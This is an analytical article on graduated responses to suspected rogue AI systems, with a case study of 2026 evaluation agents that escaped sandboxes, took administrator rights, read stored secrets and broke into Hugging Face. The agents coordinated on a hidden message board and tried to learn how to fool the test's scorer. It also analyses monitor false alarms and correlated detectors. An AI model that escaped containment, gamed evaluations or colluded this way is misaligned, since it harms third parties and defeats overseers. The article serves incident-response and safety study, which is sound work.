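# Graduated responses short of destruction against suspected rogue AI systems

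## What a graduated response to a suspected rogue AI is

A graduated response to a suspected rogue AI system is a planned series of increasingly severe measures, each tied to the evidence and the danger. "Rogue" means the system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. "Suspected" means there is some evidence of this, but the system may not be rogue. Responders can watch the system more closely, restrict what it may do, pause it, cut its computing power or network access, isolate it, or put it in secure storage. These steps all stop short of elimination, which destroys the system and serves below as the endpoint for comparison.

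### Models, weights and running copies

A model is a trained AI program, such as the one behind a chatbot. Models of the same design differ mostly in their weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Each running copy is an instance, and a developer may run thousands of instances at once, each on a different task. Developers also save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is a checkpoint.

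Stopping an instance does far less than eliminating the model, because the developer or a thief with a copy of the weights can start an identical one moments later. To eliminate the model, someone has to delete the weights from every data centre, backup and partner company that holds them, along with any late checkpoint that a little more training would turn into much the same system.

Ordinary terms like "shutdown" obscure this difference. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for restricting AI models after release, uses "shutdown" to cover four measures: withdrawing a model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, destroying the data and systems associated with it, and banning redeployment until an independent review approves it. Three of these can leave the model's weights intact, and only the destruction can't be undone if the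 suspicion turns out to be wrong.

An instance also holds information that the weights lack: the text it has processed so far, the files it has written, and the passwords it holds. Stopping it carelessly can erase this information, which may be the best evidence of what it was doing. The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published in 2012 by the US standards agency NIST for ordinary computer intrusions, recommends taking a snapshot of a machine as soon as suspicion arises, before investigators alter its state.

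All of this assumes that the developer knows where the weights are. Once a developer publishes them, nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of AI safety research priorities, describes the risks of such a model as spreading across borders irreversibly. Responders can still act against a published model, but only on the machines they can reach.

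### What "rogue" covers, and what responders know

The word "rogue" is used for more than hostile AI systems, although it suggests hostility and the gravest cases that researchers discuss do involve a system that sets out to defeat human control. A Reuters story, which FBC News carried as *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026), applied "went rogue" to an agent that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 while trying to satisfy the goal of its test. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, defines a loss-of-control scenario by whether the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, regardless of motive.

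Motive still matters to the choice of response, though perhaps less than it first appears. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates adversarial incidents, in which a system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones, such as many automated systems interacting faster than people can follow, because an adversary adapts to countermeasures, while an accidental spiral ends once someone breaks the interactions that sustain it. An agent that merely pursues its task too far falls between the two. It has no hostile intent, but when responders block one route to its goal, it may look for another. Responders trying to contain it would be wise to assume that it will adapt.

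Some definitions of "loss of control" apply too late to be useful here. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Gruetzemacher follows, reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A graduated response begins well before that, while control is still easy to regain and the facts are unclear.

The facts are usually unclear. NIST warns incident handlers to expect "ambiguous, contradictory, and incomplete" symptoms. An alarming log entry may come from a rogue system, a software fault, a human intruder using the system's credentials, an oversensitive monitor, or an instruction that an authorised colleague forgot to mention. Staff can also underestimate a real warning. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that staff investigated an alert on June 27 and judged that the evaluation did not need to stop.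 *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

### The measures

The table lists the measures roughly in order of severity. Quarantine means running the system in an isolated environment to study it. Weight escrow means storing the weights without running them, with set conditions for release or deletion. Either a custodian holds the weights or several parties hold the keys to them. The times are rough orders of magnitude for a system on one developer's machines, and they exclude the investigation that should come before any reversal.

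| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves possible | Time to undo | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Nothing directly; people notice harm sooner | Everything the system could do before | None | Developer, business using the system, protective AI |
| Narrower permissions | Use of particular tools, accounts or data; long unsupervised runs | Misuse of the permissions that remain | Minutes | Developer, business using the system |
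| Forced pause | All work by the chosen instances | Programs that the instances have already started elsewhere; a later restart | Minutes, if someone saved the state | Developer, cloud provider; government by order |
| Cutting computing power | Running the model on the hardware concerned | Running it on other hardware that holds a copy | Hours to days | Developer, cloud provider; government by order |
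| Cutting network access | Contact with outside systems and other instances | Activity inside the cut-off environment | Minutes for one machine, far longer for a region | Developer, cloud or internet provider; government by order |
| Quarantine | Action outside the isolated environment | Study, and influence on the people doing the study | Days to weeks | Developer, with or without outside experts |
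| Weight escrow | Running the stored copies | Release, theft from the custodian, use of copies outside escrow | As long as the release conditions take | Developer and custodian; government by order |
| Elimination | Running the deleted copies ever again | Use of copies that nobody found | No way back; retraining gives a different model | Whoever controls every copy |

Responders can combine the measures in this list or skip the milder ones. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes such restrictions as a spectrum from which developers can apply several at once. Combining them is often sensible. A developer might cut one agent's network access but keep it running for observation, and only monitor the other instances of the same model. If copies of the system are already spreading, starting with closer monitoring would waste critical time.

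Reversing a measure does not reverse its effects. O'Brien, Ee and Williams note that a shutdown can break the products customers have built on a model, and that in some industries this could cause loss of life or serious economic harm. They compare this with earlier withdrawals. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, so hardly anyone had come to depend on either. Many more people would depend on a model that hospitals and power companies had used for a year. The framework's remedies include a list of safety-critical customers who keep their access when others lose it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* lists a similar measure for regulators to consider, which is to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

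The lists in both documents are also biased towards measures that help against misuse. O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote about models that companies offer to outside customers, so many of their measures restrict people by blocking certain users, capping the number of prompts per hour, or limiting who may retrain the model. These restrictions do little about an agent that is already loose inside the developer's own research network, where no customer is involved. The limits on autonomy, the limits on tools, and the power switch carry over best to that case.

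### Where the idea comes from

The distinction between containing a threat and removing it comes from computer security. The 2012 NIST guide divides incident response into a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Containment prevents further damage and, according to NIST, gives responders time to work out a proper remedy. Eradication removes what the intruder left behind, such as malicious software and hijacked accounts, though according to the guide some incidents do not need it. Recovery returns the systems to normal, often from clean backups.

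NIST's criteria for choosing a containment measure apply to AI with little change. Responders should weigh the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, the services that people will lose, the time and resources the measure takes, how completely it works, and how long it is meant to last. NIST's examples of duration are an emergency fix for four hours, a workaround for two weeks, and a permanent solution. An expiry date is useful when a measure is based on suspicion, because someone then has to decide again. NIST also warns that containment can itself cause harm, because a malicious program may destroy the data on its machine when it loses its connection.

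*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 2012 guide. It dropped the earlier guide's cycle because incidents, once rare and over within a day or two, now happen often and can take weeks or months to recover from. It keeps containment, eradication and recovery but divides them between two broader functions, Respond and Recover. It defines containment as preventing the expansion of an incident.

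The analogy with an ordinary intrusion is imperfect because the organisation often wants the suspected AI system back in service, whereas it loses nothing by deleting foreign malware. Restoring from a clean backup is also harder, because an earlier checkpoint may already contain the tendency that caused the trouble, and nobody can determine whether it does by scanning the file for a known virus.

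The other source is the strategy of nuclear crises. In 1965 the American strategist Herman Kahn described a "ladder" of 44 rungs between a diplomatic quarrel and total war. According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), the ladder starts at an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and passes six thresholds on the way to "spasm war", in which a nation fires its entire arsenal. Kahn was arguing against a common belief that any escalation would become an unstoppable rush to disaster, as Prospect explains. In *On Escalation*, he argued that leaders face a decision at each rung before going further. He offered the list as an aid to understanding, as Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) notes, and did not expect every crisis to follow it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on the same problems at the time, treated war as a form of bargaining,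 in which an opponent learns from a limited step what may come next.

Gruetzemacher adapts the ladder to AI but changes its purpose. Kahn's and Schelling's steps were partly signals to an opponent who could read them and back down. With an AI system, the steps serve mainly to keep the response proportionate and to determine who must approve it, so that more severe measures (he sorts them into three classes) need higher authority. He wants each step to stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. For accidental incidents he prefers circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that trip at a preset limit and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash.

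### Who might respond

The developer can apply nearly everything in the table, since it normally holds the weights, logs and controls. It also bears the consequences of a false alarm and has an obvious interest in deciding that an alarm is false. Bengio and colleagues find that responsibility for AI agents is in practice spread across developers, businesses that use the agents, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that none can ensure safety alone.

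Many models run on computers rented from cloud providers. A provider can quickly cut power and connections to these computers, though it may know little about what a model is doing. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider authorising cloud and internet providers in advance to contain certain incidents automatically. They add that a provider may notice malicious activity before its customers do, because it can compare events across all of them.

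Governments can compel companies to take graduated measures. A bill called the *AI Kill Switch Act* would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to take action proportionate to an incident, up to shutting the system down. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, so even a shutdown would not destroy the system.

A rival developer has no access to the suspect AI's weights, but it can block the AI's agents from its own services, warn others and lend expertise. Its accusations need checking because it profits when a competitor's product goes offline.

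The last possible responder is a protective AI, an AI system assigned to detect and stop other AI systems that break rules or agreements made for people's safety. Its main appeal is speed. Gruetzemacher places "countermeasure AI" among the mildest measures, next to closer monitoring. That category seems too mild for one proposed version, which would hunt down and eradicate a rogue system across the networks it has reached, because he thinks such an AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target to work. He regards such tools as hypothetical for now.

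### Two intuitions in conflict

One common intuition about these measures is that responders will often be wrong, so they should prefer steps they can reverse. A developer that pauses an innocent system loses some hours of work, whereas one that deletes it loses the model and the chance to find out that it was innocent. Preserving the weights also helps when the suspicion is correct, because investigators can study what went wrong and look for the same fault in other models.

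The second intuition is that a dangerous system left in existence may return. A custodian can be careless, a government can change its mind, and a company under commercial pressure can persuade itself that the problem is fixed. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment before anyone has neutralised the threat puts everyone back where they started, possibly facing a system that kept dormant copies of itself for that moment. But he accepts that a system may survive in a contained state, and he thinks containment alone is enough for recovery to begin, though the recovery would be harder and more painful. The risk of hidden copies is also a poor argument for deletion in particular, because deleting the known weights doesn't remove the hidden ones. The two intuitions conflict mainly over quarantine and escrow, when responders hold every copy of a system they have good reason to fear and must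 decide whether to keep it.

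## How OpenAI and Hugging Face responded to escaped agents in July 2026

Between June 27 and July 29, 2026, OpenAI went from watching a group of misbehaving agents to locking away the weights of the model that ran most of them. In between, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody planned OpenAI's measures as a graduated response, but they grew more severe much as one would, and the public record of them is unusually detailed.

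The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with no direct internet access, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in an internal software service that the sandboxes shared. About 95% of them ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already offered to the public (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

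These investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and OpenAI gave them transcripts of what the agents did. By agreement with OpenAI, they didn't assess its response, so the record of it comes mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

### The early alarms

The first known warning came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's accounts mention no response. On June 27 a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw the agents using the shared service to leave each other messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue.

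Pausing the test at this point would have meant only some lost computing time and a delayed result, since no customer depended on it. Nobody ordered a pause, and this may have been because the alert looked like normal activity for a hacking test. But the agents had gained administrator rights over the shared service the day before, and they kept them until July 5.

OpenAI then responded much more firmly. The agents' traffic crashed the shared service late on July 4, and the next day responders found accounts and programs the agents had set up on it. Responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service, fixing the flaw they had found and tightening the limits on what agents could request. The new version was running less than six hours after responders opened a security incident. Evaluations resumed on July 7.

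This fixed the fault that responders had diagnosed, and the agents' first attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But just after midnight UTC on July 8, they reached the internet by another route, and that afternoon they set up a new message board.

OpenAI had repaired the service and restarted the same model. The rebuild happened to erase the old message board, but the model had been in training while agents were using the board, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of the probing and unauthorised messaging. Rebuilding the service could not remove that tendency, which was in the model's weights. The test was also unchanged, and 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These 198 tasks, some of which may be impossible, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Responders had learned how the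 agents took over the service before anyone in charge understood why they had tried.

### How Hugging Face shut the agents out

From Saturday, July 11 to Monday, July 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and copied four private code repositories. Their control spread from one server across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

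Hugging Face discovered the intrusion from a pattern picked out by the language models it was already using to sort its security alerts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their footholds, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerting so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

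Hugging Face cut the agents' access on July 13, a date supported by the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. Activity against Hugging Face had already fallen sharply, however, after many of the agents' runs ended at once early on July 12. These included the runs of every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators identified. The investigators do not know why the runs ended.

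Hugging Face lost time reconstructing the attack because it first sent the logs to leading commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests. The filters could not distinguish a victim's investigation from an attacker's work. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. With it, Hugging Face analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the days it would normally have expected, and no stolen credentials left its systems during the analysis. It advises other defenders to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident.

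Hugging Face did all this without knowing whose agents they were. It suspected a major AI lab because the attack was so sophisticated, according to SFist's *OpenAI Says Its Technology Acted on Its Own* (2026), but its public disclosure on July 16 named neither a developer nor a model. A victim can contain an intrusion without identifying the attacker. But Hugging Face could only protect its own systems, not stop the agents or reach the weights, and from July 13 agents turned back to OpenAI's own research network.

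### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had exposed any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't yet suspect its own agents.

Two days later, on July 19, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity on the shared service at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created a new administrator account, so much of that day's damage to OpenAI's own systems happened after the alert.

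The connection to Hugging Face emerged on July 20, partly by luck. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because the intruder in its systems had used them. Its investigation had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

Nine days had passed since the agents first broke in. If the two companies had compared technical evidence on July 17, they might have found the link three days sooner, although OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed the server's name. The delay probably did Hugging Face little further harm, since it had shut the agents out a week earlier, but it led to the compromise of OpenAI's research cluster.

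### From one evaluation to a whole model family

Once OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked another company, it escalated quickly.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 19 | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs | Ended the agents' current work |
| July 20 | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created; disabled 311 storage areas they used for messages | Took away footholds and their main means of coordination |
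| July 20 | Blocked all new ExploitGym runs; denied outbound network access to all research sandboxes | Cut off any remaining agents, along with unrelated research |
| By July 23 | Shut down workloads of the research model's family; locked the weights | Stopped most use of the family but missed one checkpoint |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and running of the research model and its derivatives | Extended the ban to models built from it |
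| July 29 | Found and shut down the missed checkpoint | Closed the known gap |
| By August 26 | Moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage; removed copies from their original locations; began changing the keys | Left fewer places from which anyone could run or steal the weights |

Cutting network access before locking the weights makes sense because responders can cut off a whole environment without knowing which agents are responsible, whereas they must find every copy of a model's weights to lock them. Cutting access gave responders time to lock the weights. It also slowed unrelated work, and OpenAI said at the time that its stricter controls slowed research. OpenAI does not explain how the July 25 order differed from the shutdown two days before, though the main difference may be that the order included derivative models.

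The most instructive failure of this stage was a missed checkpoint. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads of the model family were shut down. On July 28, in an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model. The next day, responders shut down another checkpoint from the same family, one that had seen little traffic. The statement may have been accurate about the main version of the model, but a reader would have assumed that the danger was contained. OpenAI took six days after the July 23 report to find this copy, even though it owned the research environment, had mobilised the whole company and had help from the security firm CrowdStrike. Deleting the model on July 23 would therefore have missed this copy as well.

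OpenAI treated the two models involved very differently. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available to the public, although agents running on it had also run commands on a Hugging Face server and copied private data. OpenAI stresses that the customer version has safeguards that were switched off for the test. In its later experiments, ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The difference in treatment looks proportionate, because only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model, which drove most of the attack, while withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol would have affected customers everywhere. However, the hundredfold figure is OpenAI's own and describes behaviour on one test.

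### What happened to the locked model

As of early December 2026, OpenAI had not announced that it had deleted the research model or returned it to use. The company's technical report leaves open a return to use, because it describes re-enabling models as a case-by-case decision, subject to restricted environments, monitoring and review.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, describes the company as "quarantining" the weights, although researchers could not run the model even in isolation. Wijk and colleagues could not question the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The arrangement is closer to weight escrow, except that OpenAI holds the weights itself and has published no specific conditions for their release or deletion.

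Locking the model also made it harder to study. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, which show what the agents did but not what the same model would do in a different situation. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators found no case of the model lying to them, but they could not rule it out. The Indian Express' *Did OpenAI’s AI agents go ‘rogue’?* (2026) reports that on July 25 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces so that all researchers could study them.

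Even so, OpenAI had good reason to keep the model offline in July. Its responders had just spent a month discovering that their supposedly isolated environments were not secure, and they had no environment they trusted to run it in.

### Why OpenAI misread the early signals

OpenAI's main explanation is that the people who saw the warning signs were not the people who could act on them. The team that noticed the message board in late May knew something that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not. The responders who investigated the June 27 alert had also identified the message board, so they apparently knew this too. The leaders saw a compromised piece of software and responded as a security team normally would.

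OpenAI also blames its incident procedures, which separated security problems from safety problems, although agents that hack to finish a task are both. In a September update published in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledges that it first understood even the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security issue. It concluded only later that the models had turned to misaligned strategies, ones that conflicted with their developers' intentions, to solve hard tasks.

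A third cause was that OpenAI had not applied its existing automated monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

This account is plausible, but it comes from the company whose conduct is in question, and it leaves the June 27 decision largely unexplained. The technical report gives no reasons for the on-call staff's advice. It says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the post OpenAI released with it on August 26 says they "should have".

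OpenAI now requires responders to pause an activity if they cannot clear a severe alert within 30 minutes. When another research model reached the internet during training in September, a top-priority alert went out within 12 minutes, but staff took nearly two and a half hours to stop the model, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. OpenAI then paused its frontier training until October 1 and restarted it without internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

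### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Many news reports described the agents as rogue, but several experts object to the term. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, as saying "It's not gone rogue." He thinks the system did what OpenAI had asked and cheated along the way. In remarks that SFist repeats, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, made the separate point that people had chosen to relax the safeguards.

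Other critics worry about who will be blamed. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that the word "rogue" can thwart investigations. If investigators concentrate on the model's behaviour and neglect the test environment and management's decisions, they may end up making the company's defence for it. This concern is practical because a U.S. Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, an essay in Social Europe, reaches a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds. It argues that real agency requires the capacity to set one's own goals, and that these agents broke out to serve a goal people had given them, so responsibility stays with whoever set the goal and the limits.

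Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* takes the opposite view, arguing that attempts to play the event down as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue miss the point.

The transcripts partly support both sides. Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reads the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues largely agree, though they think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. That fits Woodward's description better than it fits a rebellion, but "it did what it was asked" is too simple, because the instructions told each agent to use only one specified flaw. Agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and of the 533 already active on the message board when the attack got going, more than 90% soon joined in.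 Some abandoned their own tasks to work for the group. A few declined and called the attack unethical.

The agents were outside OpenAI's control, so they were rogue whatever their motive. That doesn't weaken the critics' point about accountability, since OpenAI chose the test, the safeguards and when to resume.

How responders describe a problem also affects which measures they choose. On July 5 OpenAI treated the problem as a fault in the environment and fixed it, and agents were back on the internet within three days. Treating the research model as the only problem would have been just as risky, because GPT-5.6 Sol had also joined the attack, and on July 19 agents running on a third OpenAI model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights.

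## Matching the measure to the strength of the suspicion

When an alert reached OpenAI's on-call staff on June 27, they had to judge how likely it was that the agents were out of control, and whether that likelihood justified stopping a test. It helps to make these judgements separately rather than merge them into a general feeling of alarm, because the likelihood depends on the evidence, while the right response also depends on each measure's drawbacks and how much harm it would prevent.

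### From an alarm to a probability

The chance that a flagged system is rogue depends on how often the detector flags innocent systems and on how common rogue systems are. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 instances, of which 100 are rogue. Its detector catches 90% of the rogue instances and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It therefore flags 90 rogue instances and 999 innocent ones, so a flagged instance has only about an 8% chance of being rogue.

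The same calculation, known as Bayes' rule, is quicker to do with odds. Before the alarm, the odds that an instance is rogue are 1 to 999. A rogue instance is 90 times as likely as an innocent one to set off the detector (90% against 1%), so one alarm raises the odds to 90 to 999. If a second, equally good detector makes its mistakes independently of the first and also raises an alarm, the odds rise by another factor of 90 and become 8,100 to 999, a probability of about 89%.

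Tests of detectors tend to understate the problem of false alarms because attacks make up a much larger share of the test data than they would of real use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors would rank an attacked session above a normal one 88% of the time, but at an attack rate of 2%, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97% to 99% of flags were correct on test data in which 87% of the runs had failed, but calculates that the figure for its combined detector would drop to 25% if 5% of runs failed, and to 6% if 1% did.

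The starting probability matters as much as the detector, and is usually the number responders know least about. They should update it as they learn more. After agents had taken over a shared service at OpenAI in early July, 1 in 1,000 was no longer a sensible starting point for the same model on the same test. If responders had started from 1 in 10, a single alarm from the detector in the example would have raised the probability to 91%.

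*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that when the number of monitored cases grows and the number of real targets does not, the chance that a flagged case is a real target falls towards zero. A developer that runs ten times as many harmless instances should expect roughly ten times as many false alarms. However, instances of one model share weights, so evidence against one is also some evidence against the rest. Responders need to track both the probability that the suspected instance is misbehaving, which bears on whether to stop it, and the probability that the model tends to misbehave, which bears on whether to lock the weights.

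### Why two alarms are seldom independent

The jump from 8% to 89% depends on the detectors making unrelated mistakes, which they rarely do. They may read the same logs, and an authorised hacking exercise may set off both. If the detectors are AI models, they were probably trained on much the same data.

Researchers have measured this overlap in AI "judges", models that decide which of two answers is better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading commercial models, each from a different company, were right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges got the same 5% of questions wrong, which would almost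 never happen if they erred independently.

Correlations of this size would make the second alarm in the example much weaker evidence. Two independent detectors that each flag 1% of innocent instances would both flag about 1 in 10,000 of them. With a correlation of 0.56, they would both flag about 56 in 10,000, and the probability that an instance flagged by both is rogue would fall from 89% to 13%. With a correlation of 0.21, that probability would be 28%. Judging answers is a different task from detecting rogue systems, so these numbers only indicate how large the effect could be.

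Buying the second detector from another company may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are more accurate. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company (0.42 against 0.40). Pairing a leading model with a smaller open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the smaller models were also much less accurate.

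Evidence of a different kind is better still, such as the stolen credentials that OpenAI and Hugging Face found separately, because two companies' records seldom contain the same error. Calling the person running a test to ask whether the activity was authorised also takes little effort and draws on information the logs may lack.

### A rule for choosing a measure

Once responders have a probability, they can compare measures by the loss to expect from each:

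Expected loss = P·r·H + C + (1 − P)·W

P is the probability that the system is rogue, H is the harm it would do if nobody acted, and r is the share of that harm that remains despite the measure. C is the loss responders bear whether or not the system is rogue, such as computing time, and W is the lasting loss if it was not rogue, such as a model nobody can recover.

The numbers in this table are invented. H is 1,000 units of harm, and the last four columns give the expected loss at different values of P.

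| Measure | r | C | W | P = 0.1% | P = 8% | P = 89% | P = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 42 | 446 | 496 |
| Pause | 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 99 | 109 |
| Escrow | 0.05 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 29 | 65 | 70 |
| Elimination | 0.04 | 20 | 200 | 220 | 207 | 78 | 62 |

Doing nothing is best below a probability of about 0.2%, monitoring from there to about 3%, pausing to about 25%, escrow to about 95%, and elimination above that. One alarm from the earlier detector therefore justifies a pause. Two independent alarms justify escrow, but two alarms with a correlation of 0.56 justify only a pause.

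The change points come from comparing the losses under each response. Pausing loses 11 units more than monitoring if the system is innocent and 391 units less if it is rogue, so pausing is worthwhile once the odds that the system is rogue exceed 11 to 391, or about 3%. *Removable Defects* (2026) derives the general rule that the best threshold is the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the loss from a missed threat. The threshold has to fall as the stakes rise, so the paper calls any system "mis-built" if nobody can adjust its threshold.

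If the possible harm is ten times larger, the three change points fall to about 0.3%, 2.6% and 66%, and a single alarm is enough to justify escrow. If the harm is ten times smaller, pausing becomes worthwhile only at 26%, and nothing harsher is worthwhile even against a system that is certainly rogue. A developer that would bear only a tenth of the harm but the full cost of a pause would therefore wait until the probability that the system is rogue reached 26%, even though 3% would be enough to justify a pause for everyone else.

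A faster threat mainly weakens the measures that rely on people reacting. If monitoring fails to prevent 90% of the harm instead of 50%, the level of suspicion at which pausing becomes worthwhile falls from about 3% to 1.4%. Escrow also becomes a worse first step, because responders may need days to find every copy of the weights, and they would do better to pause the system while they search. They also have less time to wait for a second alarm, as the damage between OpenAI's alert and its first forced stops on July 19 showed, so they need to have settled the threshold beforehand.

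The rule is least reliable at the top of the scale. Elimination is the best choice in the example only because it leaves 4% of the harm, while escrow leaves 5%. That one-point difference is a guess about the chance that a stored system returns, and if both measures left 4%, elimination would never be the better choice. The rule is also unreliable when H is very large. With a harm of a million units, elimination becomes the best choice at a probability of only 2%, so anyone who can persuade others that the harm would be large enough can justify deletion on very weak evidence. Estimates of H therefore need evidence, just as estimates of P do.

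### The value of keeping an option open

The formula treats each choice as final, but responders learn more after they act, and some measures let them use what they learn.

Two economics papers established the value of this freedom: Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). Their standard case is a piece of wild land that someone wants to develop. Building on it is irreversible, but an owner who leaves it alone can still build next year. Fisher and Hanemann's *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (1986) explains that a decision-maker who ignores the prospect of learning more about the land's future value will underestimate the benefit of preserving it and lean too far towards building now. This holds even for someone who does not dislike risk and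 cares only about average outcomes.

With the invented numbers, at a probability of 97%, elimination has a slightly lower expected loss than escrow, 65 against 69. But suppose that investigators can settle the question while the weights are in storage, before the stored system does any harm. Responders could then lock the weights now, delete them if the system proves to be rogue and return the model to service if it does not. This plan has an expected loss of 59, lower than that of deleting the weights at once. Information that arrives after deletion cannot change which measure responders choose.

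The same reasoning can favour early action. Fisher and Hanemann studied the irreversible harm that inaction can cause, as when polluters damage a lake so badly that its trout never return. An authority can lift controls it imposed too early, but it cannot bring back the trout if it waits too long. A similar asymmetry arises when a rogue system copies itself onto computers its developer cannot reach. Option value is therefore a reason to avoid both delay and deletion, and to prefer the measures between them.

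Fisher and Hanemann's model assumes that information arrives at the same rate whatever the decision-maker does, but with AI the measure itself affects how much responders learn. A system still running under close watch produces new evidence, whereas the model that OpenAI locked away could not answer investigators' questions. By this standard, quarantine keeps more options open than escrow, but at a higher risk.

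Economists have also disagreed about how far the result extends beyond all-or-nothing decisions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than most researchers had recognised, but identifies conditions in which it fails. Deleting every copy of a model is about as close to an all-or-nothing decision as responders will face, so the original argument applies well to deletion and less clearly to a choice between tighter and looser permissions.

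### Proportionality in law and ethics

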